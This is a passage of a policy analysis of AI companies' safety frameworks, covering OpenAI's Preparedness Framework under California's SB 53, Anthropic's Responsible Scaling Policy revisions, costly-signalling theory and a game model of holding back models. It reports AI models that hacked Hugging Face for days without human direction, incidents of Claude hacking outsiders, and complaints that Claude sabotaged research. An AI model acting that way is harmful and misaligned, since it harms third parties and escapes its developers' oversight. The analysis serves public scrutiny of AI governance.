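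The Midas Project could make its case because OpenAI had published both the framework and a detailed system card. OpenAI might have avoided the accusation if the card had been less candid. Under SB 53, outsiders have few ways to detect a breach besides reading what developers publish. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

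No public finding has resolved the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. The attorney general's office told Nolan it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. A week later, Bonta told Reuters he was building a programme to hold AI companies accountable.

OpenAI's legal position has also changed since then. In February, Nolan described the commitments in the Preparedness Framework as legally binding in California. In July, after OpenAI published its separate legal document, Nolan called the same framework voluntary. The legal document doesn't contain the disputed safeguard, so a similar accusation might now be harder to bring under SB 53. But OpenAI says in the legal document that the two documents together describe its practices, and refers readers to the voluntary one for details of who makes decisions. A court could still decide that parts of the voluntary framework are enforceable.

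### Did OpenAI keep its promise to halt?

The attack on Hugging Face in July raised the question of whether OpenAI's models had become Critical under the company's Preparedness Framework. If so, the framework required OpenAI to halt their development until it had specified adequate safeguards. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*, Nolan (2026) reports that several experts said the models appeared to meet the definition because they had exploited an unknown flaw and needed no human direction.

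The models may not have met either part of the definition. The first part requires a model to exploit flaws "of all severity levels" in many critical systems, and Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, acknowledged that the flaws used in July might not qualify. The second part requires a new strategy against a well-defended target. The models carried out about 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July, according to Politico's account in the California State Assembly paper. But Hugging Face considered their techniques within the reach of most skilled hackers, and was more impressed by their speed. It is unclear from the framework whether a familiar attack at inhuman speed counts as a new strategy.

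OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's questions about the rating. The attack also weakened the defence OpenAI gave in February, because these models had plainly worked for days without direction. Johnston asked where the misalignment safeguards were now.

Officials began to investigate, apparently under broader laws. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) relayed a Politico report that Bonta had opened an inquiry and was watching whether AI companies complied with laws such as those on consumer protection and data security. A binding agreement with California from OpenAI's 2025 restructuring also required an internal committee to review each model's safety. The Alabama Attorney General's Office issued a subpoena under that state's consumer protection law. OpenAI can therefore face legal trouble over safety even if it follows its SB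 53 framework exactly.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out Critical abilities in Astra, an upcoming model that was not involved in the attack. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, as High. It doesn't specify the rating of the more capable, unreleased model that was also involved.

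OpenAI paused only the internal activities involving Astra that failed to meet stricter security requirements. It also began monitoring every use of the model as an agent and could interrupt risky actions. This was much closer to the protection the Midas Project had wanted in February. Later that month, OpenAI said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to Reuters' *US State Launches Probe into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

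Whether the partial pause kept OpenAI's promise depends on what "cannot rule out" means. If the duty to halt applies only once OpenAI concludes that a model is Critical, the company did more than its framework required. But it had applied the High safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex because of similar doubt. By that reasoning, it should have stopped all development of Astra until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

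Even then, the halt could have been very short, because the framework's table requires OpenAI only to have "specified" the safeguards before it resumes. Elsewhere, the framework requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development. Its detailed examples cover safeguards only for High models, and in 2025 OpenAI expected to update the document before any model became Critical. Without a published Critical standard, outsiders can't tell whether the controls OpenAI announced in August were strict enough for work on Astra to continue.

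## Can reputation be told apart from other motives?

Companies can go beyond a safety minimum for very different reasons. Suppose a developer holds back a new model for a month of extra tests. It might have any of these motives:

- reputation, if it expects customers, staff or officials to think better of it;
- conviction, if its leaders think the model could hurt people and would care even if nobody heard about the delay;
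- fear of liability, if its lawyers expect a court to ask what tests it ran;
- pre-emption, if it hopes legislators will decide that they don't need a law on testing;
- raising rivals' costs, if it wants the month of tests to become compulsory because competitors would find it harder to afford;
- technical need, if the model is unreliable and engineers need the month to fix it.

A developer can have several of these motives at once, and it will usually mention only conviction in public.

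### Costly signals

Saying that you care about safety takes little effort, and a careless developer would say it too. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, a political science paper, describes the general problem, which is that people can't credibly reveal what they privately know when others can see that they would gain by lying. An expensive action may be more convincing, because a careless developer would be less willing to pay for it.

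Imbrie, Daniels and Toner (2023) applied this idea to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They describe a costly signal as a statement or action that the sender cannot back down from without a loss, and distinguish four kinds. A developer ties its hands when it publicly promises to test its models, since breaking the promise would embarrass it. It sinks costs when it pays at the start, for example to build test facilities. It pays installment costs over time, for example to check a system continuously. Reducible costs also come at the start, but the developer may earn them back later, for instance if a model that is easier to interpret also sells better.

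Imbrie and colleagues use Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, as an example. Anthropic had built Claude before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but held it back until another company had released something similar. Imbrie and colleagues treated the lost revenue as an installment cost. They thought Anthropic wanted to encourage responsible norms in the industry, not to win a larger market share later.

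Delaying Claude's release probably cost Anthropic a lot of revenue. In early 2026 ChatGPT's mobile audience was still far larger than Claude's, although nobody knows whether Claude would have been as popular as ChatGPT if it had come out first. Anthropic may also have used the time to improve Claude, in which case it lost less revenue than it seems.

The paper caused a dispute at OpenAI because Helen Toner, who co-wrote it, sat on the company's board. In an email reported by the New York Times and cited by Futurism, Sam Altman reprimanded her and said the paper put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*, Altman then allegedly tried to have Toner removed and misrepresented some directors' views to others. He reportedly called his approach "ham-fisted"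 but not manipulative. The board dismissed him that November, but he returned four and a half days later and Toner lost her seat. The directors' distrust of Altman went beyond this dispute, but his reaction to the paper suggests that he thought OpenAI's reputation for safety was worth defending, at least in front of a regulator.

A costly action doesn't always reveal conviction, because reputation may repay the cost. Suppose a delay costs a developer 10 in lost profit and earns it *R* in reputation. A developer that cares about the danger also values the delay itself at 6, so it will delay if

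6 + *R* > 10.

A developer that cares only about profit will delay if *R* > 10. If *R* is between 4 and 10, only a developer that also cares about safety delays, so outsiders can infer that it cares about safety. If *R* is 12, both delay, and outsiders learn nothing about their motives.

The more people reward caution, the less a cautious act shows about a company's motives. Holding Claude back in 2022, when few people had heard of Anthropic, was better evidence of conviction than a similar delay would be today.

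### Four tests of motive

The motives predict different behaviour, so we can look for four patterns.

| Motive | More effort where outsiders can see it? | More effort after a scandal? | Continues when it costs sales? | Wants the same duty for everyone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation | Yes | Yes | Only if the good name is worth more | Usually not, because the company would no longer stand out |
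| Conviction | Not necessarily | Only if the scandal revealed a danger | Yes, as far as the company can afford it | Yes |
| Fear of liability | Where a court could see it | Yes, if lawsuits become likelier | If the expected damages are larger | Either |
| Pre-emption | Where legislators can see it | Yes, if a law becomes likelier | Until the threat of a law passes | No |
| Raising rivals' costs | Where it might influence a rule | Yes, if a stricter rule becomes possible | If competitors would lose more | Yes |
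| Technical need | No | Only if the scandal revealed a fault | Yes, if the product needs it | No |

The White House pledge scores were much higher for marking AI-generated content than for securing model weights. The gap may reflect concern for reputation, but it may also arise because the scores were based on public documents, which contain less about secret work. Evaluators with the same kind of access as employees could make a fairer comparison. Companies can also favour visible work out of conviction. Amodei describes Anthropic's strategy as a "Race to the Top", which relies on recruits, customers and competitors noticing its practices. A company that sincerely wanted to change its industry would publicise its safety work as eagerly as one that wanted praise.

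A company that improves safety after a scandal may be protecting its reputation, but it may also be responding to legal risk or to what its engineers learned about the product. Its response to a near miss that never became public would be a better test. If it responded as strongly as it would to a public accident, reputation could hardly be the main reason.

Lost sales are good evidence against a motive of quick profit but weaker evidence against a reputational motive, since a company may give up sales this year to build a reputation that helps it earn more later.

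A company's support for a rule that applies to all developers helps distinguish conviction from a wish to stand out, but a company that wants to raise its rivals' costs would support the rule too. A company acting from conviction should accept even a version that burdens it more than its competitors.

### Calvin's criticism of Anthropic

In October 2026, a draft federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices leaked. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that safety advocates said the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Anthropic defended the draft but promised changes. On 19 October, Nathan Calvin of Encode, who had also criticised OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex, wrote that Anthropic was "still not really engaging with the heart" of the issue.

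Calvin listed nine things that made him question what kind of company Anthropic was. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, sets them out. Four concern its growth: a team designing its own chips, deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on speeding up AI research, and Claude's leading role in 26% of AI development tasks. The other five concern its conduct:

- It dropped its promise to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk.
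- It wrote a separate compliance framework with no binding provisions on using models internally.
- It told Congress that incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, and later walked the letter back.
- It commented, after the White House Accord, that "you can't do safety from second place".
- Its draft bill would override much state law and set a very high bar for the federal government to block a model.

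Several of these decisions left Anthropic freer to choose how much risk to take. This is a serious objection because a company can spend heavily on safeguards it chooses and still resist any that others could impose.

### Amodei's list of costly decisions

Amodei replied on 21 October with nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic commercially and made AI safer. Besides strict biology safeguards and the delayed release of its Mythos-class models, he listed:

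- supporting SB 53;
- publishing an essay on AI policy;
- the dispute with the Defense Department;
- supporting export controls;
- refusing to sell to Chinese-controlled companies;
- publishing extensive safety reports;
- giving 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund.

He saw Calvin's points about growth as ordinary business and defended the policy changes as necessary flexibility. He accepted that the company could have handled the letter, the comment and the bill better.

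One of his strongest claims is that Anthropic argued for a stricter version of SB 53 than California passed, at a time when supporting AI regulation was politically dangerous. The White House's AI adviser did publicly accuse the company of regulatory capture, or using regulation to serve its own interests, as 404 Media reported.

Both men chose examples that helped their case. To judge how Anthropic weighs safety against profit, we would also need to know how often it rejected a safeguard as too expensive, and how much money was at stake in each decision. Anthropic earlier described the revenue it gave up by refusing Chinese-controlled customers as "significant", but a significant sum for a start-up may be trivial for a company with billions in sales. It is also hard to tell how much any one signal adds to Anthropic's credibility when there are so many at once. Quek (2016), in *Are Costly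 Signals More Credible?*, notes that this difficulty affects nearly all research on costly signals.

Anthropic's biology safeguards seem to reflect conviction or fear of a disaster more than a wish for praise. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei said they are so strict that biologists joke about them and that competitors sometimes use them as a selling point against Anthropic. Customers notice refused requests but almost never see a prevented attack, so the safeguards are a poor way to win their praise. Amodei says Anthropic adopted them because of worrying results in trials of whether its models help people with dangerous biology, and because it had blocked possible attempts to use the models for bioweapons. This evidence doesn't separate conviction from fear of a disaster, since an attack planned with Claude could ruin Anthropic through lawsuits and lost trust.

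Anthropic's delay in releasing the Mythos-class models is harder to interpret. It had the models in February 2026 and made them generally available in June, after strengthening their safeguards against cyberattacks. Until then, it gave access only to a few cyber-defence partners, Constantin reports. Amodei wrote that the company "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If the lead was six months, a four-month delay would have used up two-thirds of it. But any developer needs time to test a new model and find enough computers to run it. If Anthropic couldn't have released the models before April, safety work delayed them by only two months. Mowshowitz accepts that the nine decisions were expensive but thinks other legitimate considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them, partly in ways the public can't see.

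The delay was also highly visible. In April, Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release to the public, according to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*. Altman accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing", index.vn reported. A security expert interviewed in the Washington Examiner's *Security expert* (2026) called the warnings hype that would help the company corner the market. The model had found real flaws in every major operating system, so the warnings weren't only hype. But warnings about a real danger can still be good advertising, because a business that reads about such a powerful model may want to buy it.

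A later restriction shows why a company's motive can remain unclear even when it loses customers. In November, the software developer Pietro Schirano complained that Claude models sabotaged machine learning research, and built a tool that sent such work to competing models. *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026) reports that an Anthropic spokesman denied that the company degraded answers while customers were using the model, but said it had limited some of Fable 5.2's AI research skills during training. Limiting those skills might slow down dangerous automated research. It might also stop competitors from using Claude to catch up with Anthropic, so the company could have a commercial reason to accept the lost sales.

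The last test is whether a company wants the same duties for everyone, and Anthropic's record on it is mixed. In November, Amodei proposed laws that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit the speed of AI development. Under these rules, Anthropic would stand out somewhat less for doing such things voluntarily, which is evidence that it isn't simply trying to stand out. But a company in the lead may benefit if everyone slows down. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei's concern may be genuine but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when he called for a slower pace.

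Anthropic's leaked draft bill is evidence on the other side. It would have required the government to go to court to stop a dangerous model. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, argued that officials could abuse the power to halt a model and that courts should apply a meaningful standard. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that the government has to act first when a mistake could be irreversible, and thought the draft put Anthropic's business interests first. Cimino's worry is reasonable because the government had recently punished Anthropic, but a company convinced that AI might cause a catastrophe should be willing to accept some risk of unfair treatment. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* similarly criticizes Amodei's earlier proposal to begin with transparency and add binding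 rules later as too slow for the dangers he describes.

### OpenAI's request to California

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed in 2025. The request came about a month after a serious security incident involving OpenAI's models. The incident almost certainly contributed to the change of position, but several motives would explain why. OpenAI needed to repair its reputation, faced possible legal trouble, and had just learned that a model can be dangerous before its release.

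The content of the request slightly favours the last explanation. OpenAI asked for monitoring while models are being trained and evaluated, which is when its own controls had failed. A company that only wanted good publicity could have supported a vaguer or more popular rule. But a specific request also makes an apology more convincing, so this evidence is weak.

Asking for a law requires almost nothing of a company until legislators act, so OpenAI's precautions are more informative than its request. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that OpenAI said tighter security for training and evaluation had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that, days before the request, the company said it was slowing the release of its Astra model. Anthropic had just said that its most capable models wouldn't need a pause if it followed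 the safeguards in its own report. OpenAI was accepting expense and delays, but it also got the unusual benefit of looking more cautious than Anthropic.

Once OpenAI was paying for these precautions, it had a reason to want competitors to pay for them too. It understood that such costs are harder for small companies to bear, because it had told Newsom in 2025 that "large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot", although it was then arguing for fewer state requirements. Darren Kimura, who suggested that stricter rules might give OpenAI this advantage, also thinks the precautions may be necessary.

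The case that OpenAI wanted to burden start-ups is weaker than it looks. Unless California lowered SB 53's revenue threshold or put the new duties elsewhere in the law, they would fall on competitors such as Google, which can easily afford them. If OpenAI lobbied to extend the rules to small developers, that would be much better evidence that it wanted to raise rivals' costs. If it kept supporting the stricter rules after public attention had moved on, reputation would be a less likely explanation.

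### Safety-washing and mixed motives

Safety-washing means making conduct look safer than it is. A company with mixed motives isn't necessarily doing this, because it can want praise for something it really did. If a developer announces a month of outside testing and the testers had a month, the announcement is true even if the developer wanted publicity. If they had only a week, the announcement is safety-washing, even if the company's leaders sincerely worry about AI.

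Detecting safety-washing requires comparing a company's claims with its conduct, which is easier than discovering its motives. The comparison is harder when the claims are ambiguous. ControlAI's *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI* argues that both Anthropic and OpenAI have published statements that sound like calls to slow down but don't actually call for it. ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on AI, calls this a deliberate way to please opposing audiences. The statements weren't false, since a careful reader could see what the companies had left out, but they would still be misleading if the companies knew that most readers would misunderstand them and relied on it.

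Making a product sound more dangerous than it is, as Altman accused Anthropic of doing, is almost the reverse of safety-washing, but it may give a company the same reputation for restraint.

Sincerity also doesn't guarantee caution. Thompson (2026) argues in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to favour its business aggressively. If Anthropic's leaders think the world is safer when the most careful company is ahead, they can sincerely defend, on safety grounds, almost anything that keeps Anthropic ahead. Amodei's argument that the Race to the Top works best from the front has this problem. Even if a test proved he was completely sincere, we wouldn't know whether Anthropic would slow down when that meant losing its lead.

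### When the motive matters

A filter that stops someone from designing a pathogen protects the public just as well if the developer installed it to impress investors. Takshashila's *Why Imperfect Actors Still Move Technology Forward* (2026) makes this point by rating intent and impact separately. A company can do something useful for selfish reasons or cause harm while meaning well. If we can measure how well a safeguard works, we can judge its present effect without knowing the motive.

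The motive matters for predicting whether a safeguard will last. Suppose two developers each run a filter that costs them 10 a year in lost sales, and both value it at 12. For the first, 9 of that comes from conviction and 3 from reputation. For the second, all 12 comes from reputation. If public interest fades and the reputational benefit halves, the filter is worth 10.5 to the first developer, which keeps it, and 6 to the second, which drops it. But if a competitor's unrestricted model raises the cost to 14, both developers have reason to drop the filter.

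When a company adopts a safeguard for reasons other than reputation, different events may lead it to weaken the safeguard. A company trying to pre-empt a law may lose interest when the bill fails, and one that fears lawsuits may relax if a legislature grants it immunity. A safeguard that the product needs to work should remain in place in both cases.

Anthropic's biology safeguards should outlast public interest in them, because praise from customers was probably never the main reason for them. They are more vulnerable to rising costs, especially now that the company has shareholders who can see what competitors earn without such strict filters. OpenAI gave up little by supporting a stronger SB 53 and would give up little by withdrawing that support. Its internal monitoring has a better chance of lasting, because the company now knows what its models can do when nobody is watching them closely.

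## Do stricter practices spread to competitors, or are they withdrawn?

When a developer adopts a stricter safeguard, its competitors can copy the safeguard or use the delay it causes to get ahead. Amodei expects them to copy it, and calls this process a Race to the Top. He means showing that a responsible practice is possible, then relying on "market-like forces" to bring it to the rest of the industry. He doesn't mean building safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

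Safety frameworks are the best test of whether stricter practices spread or are withdrawn, because we can follow them from the start. Anthropic published the first one in 2023, its main competitors followed, and California, New York and the EU turned the idea into rules. Meanwhile, OpenAI and Anthropic loosened some of their promises.

### The first framework

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It consisted mainly of promises to put stricter safeguards in place if a model became able to do certain dangerous things. The policy grouped these safeguards into AI Safety Levels. Level 3, for example, mainly aimed to stop people with modest skills and resources from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic left level 4 and above largely undefined because it couldn't yet tell what such capable models would need. If the safeguards weren't ready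 in time, the company would pause.

In its own assessment from February 2026, Anthropic says it had hoped that making safeguards a condition of launching a model would lead staff to build them in time. It had also hoped that other developers would adopt similar policies, which might become industry standards or shape laws, and that governments would recognize the danger when a model crossed a threshold. At the highest levels, it expected to need governments' help because one company couldn't provide the safeguards alone.

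Anthropic's policy worked internally at least once. To meet level 3, the company built the classifiers that block requests about dangerous weapons, and it switched on the full set of safeguards in May 2025. Holden Karnofsky, who later led the policy's rewrite, thinks Anthropic wouldn't have made its models as hard to misuse in this area without something like the policy. The work involved many teams with other priorities, and the policy gave them a common goal. Karnofsky is less sure that the goal deserved so much of their effort.

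### Imitation or a common cause?

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its first Preparedness Framework |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes a framework; days later, companies at the Seoul summit promise to write one |
| February 2025 | The Seoul deadline; Amazon, Meta and Microsoft publish frameworks, and xAI a draft |
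| April 2025 | OpenAI adds a clause on competitors with weaker safeguards |
| July to December 2025 | The EU's Code of Practice, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act adopt the idea |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its implied pledge to pause |

According to GovAI, 11 other companies had followed Anthropic by early 2026. That makes 12 in all, the same number that Bengio and colleagues counted.

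Anthropic credits its policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks. The order of events is consistent with this, and all three frameworks link dangerous abilities to stricter safeguards. GovAI, which has less interest in praising Anthropic, also says that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's policy. Some also copied a specific safeguard, classifiers for biological weapons.

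But the companies were also responding to the same outside events. The British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its November 2023 AI summit. The request came after Anthropic published its policy and before OpenAI did. Karnofsky and METR had developed the basic idea that year and were promoting it, so a competitor could have taken it directly from them. Google DeepMind published its framework in the week before the Seoul summit.

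The later dates are even stronger evidence of the summit's influence. Nine of the 12 frameworks came out after companies made the Seoul pledge, and at least four of those nine came out in the month of its deadline. The shared deadline explains this cluster much better than competition does. If companies had adopted frameworks because they were losing recruits or customers to Anthropic, the dates would probably be spread out, since each company would have felt the pressure at a different time.

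Sixteen companies signed the pledge at the Seoul summit and four joined later, so by GovAI's count at least eight of the 20 still had no comparable framework a year after the deadline. We would expect this from a pledge without penalties. The companies that complied probably had more to lose from bad publicity, expected a law, or already had staff working on the subject.

Imitation and summit pressure may also have worked together. The organisers at Seoul could ask companies for a framework with risk thresholds partly because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published examples. Anthropic's example therefore probably influenced the content of companies' frameworks, and the summit influenced when they published them. Much less evidence supports the market forces that Amodei emphasises. Recruits may have carried the idea between companies, as he says they do with other practices,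 but nobody has published figures on this.

A better test would be a developer that had signed no commitments and faced no legal requirement, but adopted a framework after losing staff or customers to a company that had one. Such a developer will become harder to find as more governments regulate frameworks.

The general format of the frameworks spread more easily than their specific requirements. Anthropic's competitors could adopt thresholds without matching Anthropic's thresholds or safeguards, and a company that wants a framework for its reputation has little reason to copy the parts that might stop a launch. SaferAI gave the median framework a score of only 18%.

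### How the idea became law

Voluntary frameworks gave legislators something to copy. Anthropic says the principles behind them helped inform the laws in California and New York and the EU's Code of Practice. GovAI goes further and calls them a foundation for all three. Karnofsky observed in policy discussions that it is much easier to require something AI developers already do than something nobody does. Officials care a great deal about whether a rule will slow the industry, and a developer that already follows the rule is evidence that it won't.

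A practice can therefore reach competitors through the law even if the market never rewards it. Once California required a framework, Meta had a reason to keep one, whether or not any customer had asked to see it.

Lawmakers mostly adopted the part of the frameworks that companies found easiest to accept. California and New York require developers to have a framework, but neither requires them to stop when a risk is too high. The EU's Code comes closer, because its signatories promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, though they set the criteria themselves.

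A law also preserves only the practices it requires. SB 53 stops a large developer from abolishing its framework but not from weakening it. Because Anthropic had a separate framework for complying with the law, it was freer to change its voluntary policy, and it did so less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect.

### Exceptions for competitors

The promises to hold back a dangerous model always had exceptions, which became broader over time. In 2023, Anthropic's policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The exception in the second version, from October 2024, was much broader, according to GovAI. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In that case,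 Anthropic promised to press the US government to regulate the risk.

OpenAI added a similar clause to its Preparedness Framework six months later. The clause lets OpenAI adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, OpenAI must confirm that this has happened and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

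The last condition prevents OpenAI from matching the least careful company, but that company can still influence how careful OpenAI is. Suppose we could rate safeguards from 0 to 10. If OpenAI is at 8 and a competitor releases a dangerous model at 3, OpenAI could drop to 4 and still be more protective than the competitor, provided it judged that the overall risk would hardly change.

Whether that judgement is reasonable depends on the danger. If anyone can already get help with a cyberattack from a competitor's unguarded model, strict filters on OpenAI's model prevent fewer attacks, because attackers will use the other one. The argument is weaker for a model that might escape its developer's control, because a competitor's badly controlled model doesn't make OpenAI's any safer, and two uncontrolled models are probably worse than one.

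These exceptions may have spread from company to company, as the frameworks did. Anthropic's broader version came before OpenAI's, but METR had recommended this kind of flexibility in 2023, so both companies may have taken the idea from METR. METR's version would have required a developer to admit that it was going ahead even though doing so was no longer safe.

### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge

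On 24 February 2026, Anthropic published version 3.0 of its policy, which no longer implied that the company would pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptably low. It kept its level 3 safeguards, so the new version didn't make any existing model less protected. What it gave up was a set of promises about future models:

| Subject | Before | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk above an acceptable level | Implied pledge to pause | No such pledge |
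| Protecting model weights from theft by states | Required for later models | Recommended for the whole industry |
| A model that can do an entry-level researcher's job | Anthropic must explain how it has made the risk acceptable | No longer a threshold |
| A competitor with better safeguards | No comparable promise | Anthropic makes a significant effort to match them if the cost is similar |

Anthropic offered the Risk Reports and the Frontier Safety Roadmap in exchange. In a Risk Report, Anthropic can state that the overall risk from AI is too high even if it has decided to go ahead. If it based that decision partly on a comparison with the risks that competitors create, the company's board and the trust that elects most of its members must approve the report.

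One of Anthropic's three reasons for the change was that its tests couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, for instance, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing didn't prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials might have settled the question, but they took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they ended.

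Anthropic also blamed politics. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments to act, but they had become more interested in competitiveness and growth. Finally, a single company might be unable to meet the highest safety levels. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

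Karnofsky adds that the old policy gave Anthropic's staff a strong incentive to conclude that a model hadn't crossed a high threshold, because declaring that it had might force the company to stop for years. He thinks promises work best when they are ambitious but achievable. Blocking dangerous biology requests was hard, but staff could see how to do it. Stopping a state's spies looked impossible in the time available, so that goal distorted the company's risk assessments without producing the safeguard.

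Karnofsky also doubts that a pause by Anthropic alone would have persuaded anyone. He expected that, in the political climate of early 2026, it would make the company look alarmist and help competitors raise money and recruit staff. He works for Anthropic, so he has an interest in defending its decision, but his argument also makes the company's earlier promise look unwise.

In November, Anthropic announced that it had met version 3.0's threshold for automated research. The old policy defined its threshold in the same way, but meeting it required at least enough security to keep a state from stealing the model. If Anthropic did not have that security by November, the old policy would have forced it to pause or use the policy's exception. Version 3.0 instead requires it to pursue the relevant goals in its Roadmap.

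### The case against the change

Critics argue that a promise is worthless if the company can rewrite it as soon as it becomes hard to keep. The old policy was supposed to restrain Anthropic when powerful models were arriving and competitors were close behind, which is the situation Anthropic now gives as a reason for changing it. Some people had relied on the pledge when they decided how far to trust the company or whether to work there. GovAI says Anthropic gave the impression that the pledge was binding and didn't correct it. Karnofsky accepts that the company gave that impression and wishes the impression had been weaker.

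Another objection is that a company can become less cautious. Anthropic argues that it shouldn't fall behind less responsible developers, but if it matches their speed and safeguards, it is no longer more responsible than they are. Its argument then depends on what it would do with its lead, which outsiders can't check.

GovAI's researchers first reacted negatively because the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have given governments a credible warning, and a report that admits the danger while defending the release won't have the same effect. The researchers became more positive after considering Anthropic's options. Anthropic could have kept the pledge and fallen behind, or kept it and used the exception, which would have tempted the company to claim that each new model added little risk. The researchers preferred dropping the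 pledge openly and publishing more about the risks.

This defence is strongest if Anthropic would never have paused, and GovAI's researchers thought a pause unlikely. But nobody can observe what the company would have done. Even a pledge that Anthropic would probably have broken could have delayed a dangerous model, since breaking it would have brought bad publicity and possibly attention from regulators. A company might accept another month of work before releasing a model to avoid that.

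GovAI also thinks that Anthropic could have made more promises that didn't depend on what its competitors do. For example, it could have set a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or required the board to approve every model above a certain level of ability. These promises would be a small burden compared with a pause, so competition doesn't explain why Anthropic left them out.

GovAI also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without publishing more in return. The Future of Life Institute later found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to stop. This doesn't prove that the other three followed Anthropic, since OpenAI had added its exception ten months earlier and all four companies faced the same competition. With withdrawals, as with new safeguards, it is hard to separate imitation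 from common causes.

### Holding back as a game

A simple game shows why companies make promises that depend on their competitors. Suppose developers A and B have each built a powerful model and must decide whether to hold it back until they have better safeguards. In the table, A's payoff comes first.

| | B holds back | B proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **A proceeds** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

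A earns more by proceeding, whatever B does. If B holds back, A gets 5 instead of 4, and if B proceeds, A gets 2 instead of 0. The same is true for B, so both proceed and get 2 each, although they would have got 4 each if both had held back.

Now suppose a developer that holds back gains a reputational bonus, *r*, from customers, staff and officials. If B holds back, A earns 4 + *r* by holding back too and 5 by proceeding, so it holds back when *r* is above 1. If B proceeds, A earns *r* by holding back and 2 by proceeding, so it holds back when *r* is above 2.

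| Bonus *r* | A's best choice if B holds back | A's best choice if B proceeds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Proceed (5 beats 4.5) | Proceed (2 beats 0.5) | Both proceed |
| 1.5 | Hold back (5.5 beats 5) | Proceed (2 beats 1.5) | Each does what it expects the other to do |
| 2.5 | Hold back (6.5 beats 5) | Hold back (2.5 beats 2) | Both hold back |

Below 1, reputation is too weak to matter, and above 2 it is strong enough that neither developer needs to worry about the other. Between 1 and 2, caution and recklessness can both last, because neither developer wants to be the only one to change. If A thinks B will hold back with probability *p*, it expects 4*p* + *r* from holding back and 3*p* + 2 from proceeding. It should therefore hold back if

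*p* > 2 − *r*.

A needs to be more than 50% sure that B will hold back if the bonus is 1.5, and more than 90% sure if the bonus is 1.1.

In this middle range, a conditional promise suits a developer. If A promised to hold back whatever B did, and B proceeded, A would get 1.5 instead of 2. Promising to hold back only if B does avoids that loss, and both get 5.5 if they trust each other. OpenAI's clause on competitors and Anthropic's version 3.0 make sense for companies in this position.

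But companies can make conditional promises they don't intend to keep. A developer with a bonus of only 0.5 would promise to hold back if its competitor did, then proceed and earn 5. Each side therefore needs a way to check what the other is doing. Developers keep their most capable models secret for months, so they will often be unsure whether a competitor is holding back. What happens then depends on how they worded the promise.

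OpenAI promises to keep its stricter safeguards until it can confirm that a competitor has released a dangerous model without them. Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. So when neither company knows what its competitors are doing, OpenAI's promise keeps its safeguards in place, while Anthropic's does not require a delay. GovAI draws a similar contrast between Anthropic's old policy, which started from strong safeguards that the company could lower, and its new one, which starts from weaker safeguards that it may raise.

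The game also shows how one company could lead the others. Suppose the bonus is 1.5 and A moves first, in public and in a way it can't easily reverse. If A holds back, B does best by holding back too, so A gets 5.5. If A proceeds, B proceeds and A gets 2. A therefore does better by holding back. This is the most favourable case for the Race to the Top. It requires that B can see A's decision and that B's own bonus is above 1.

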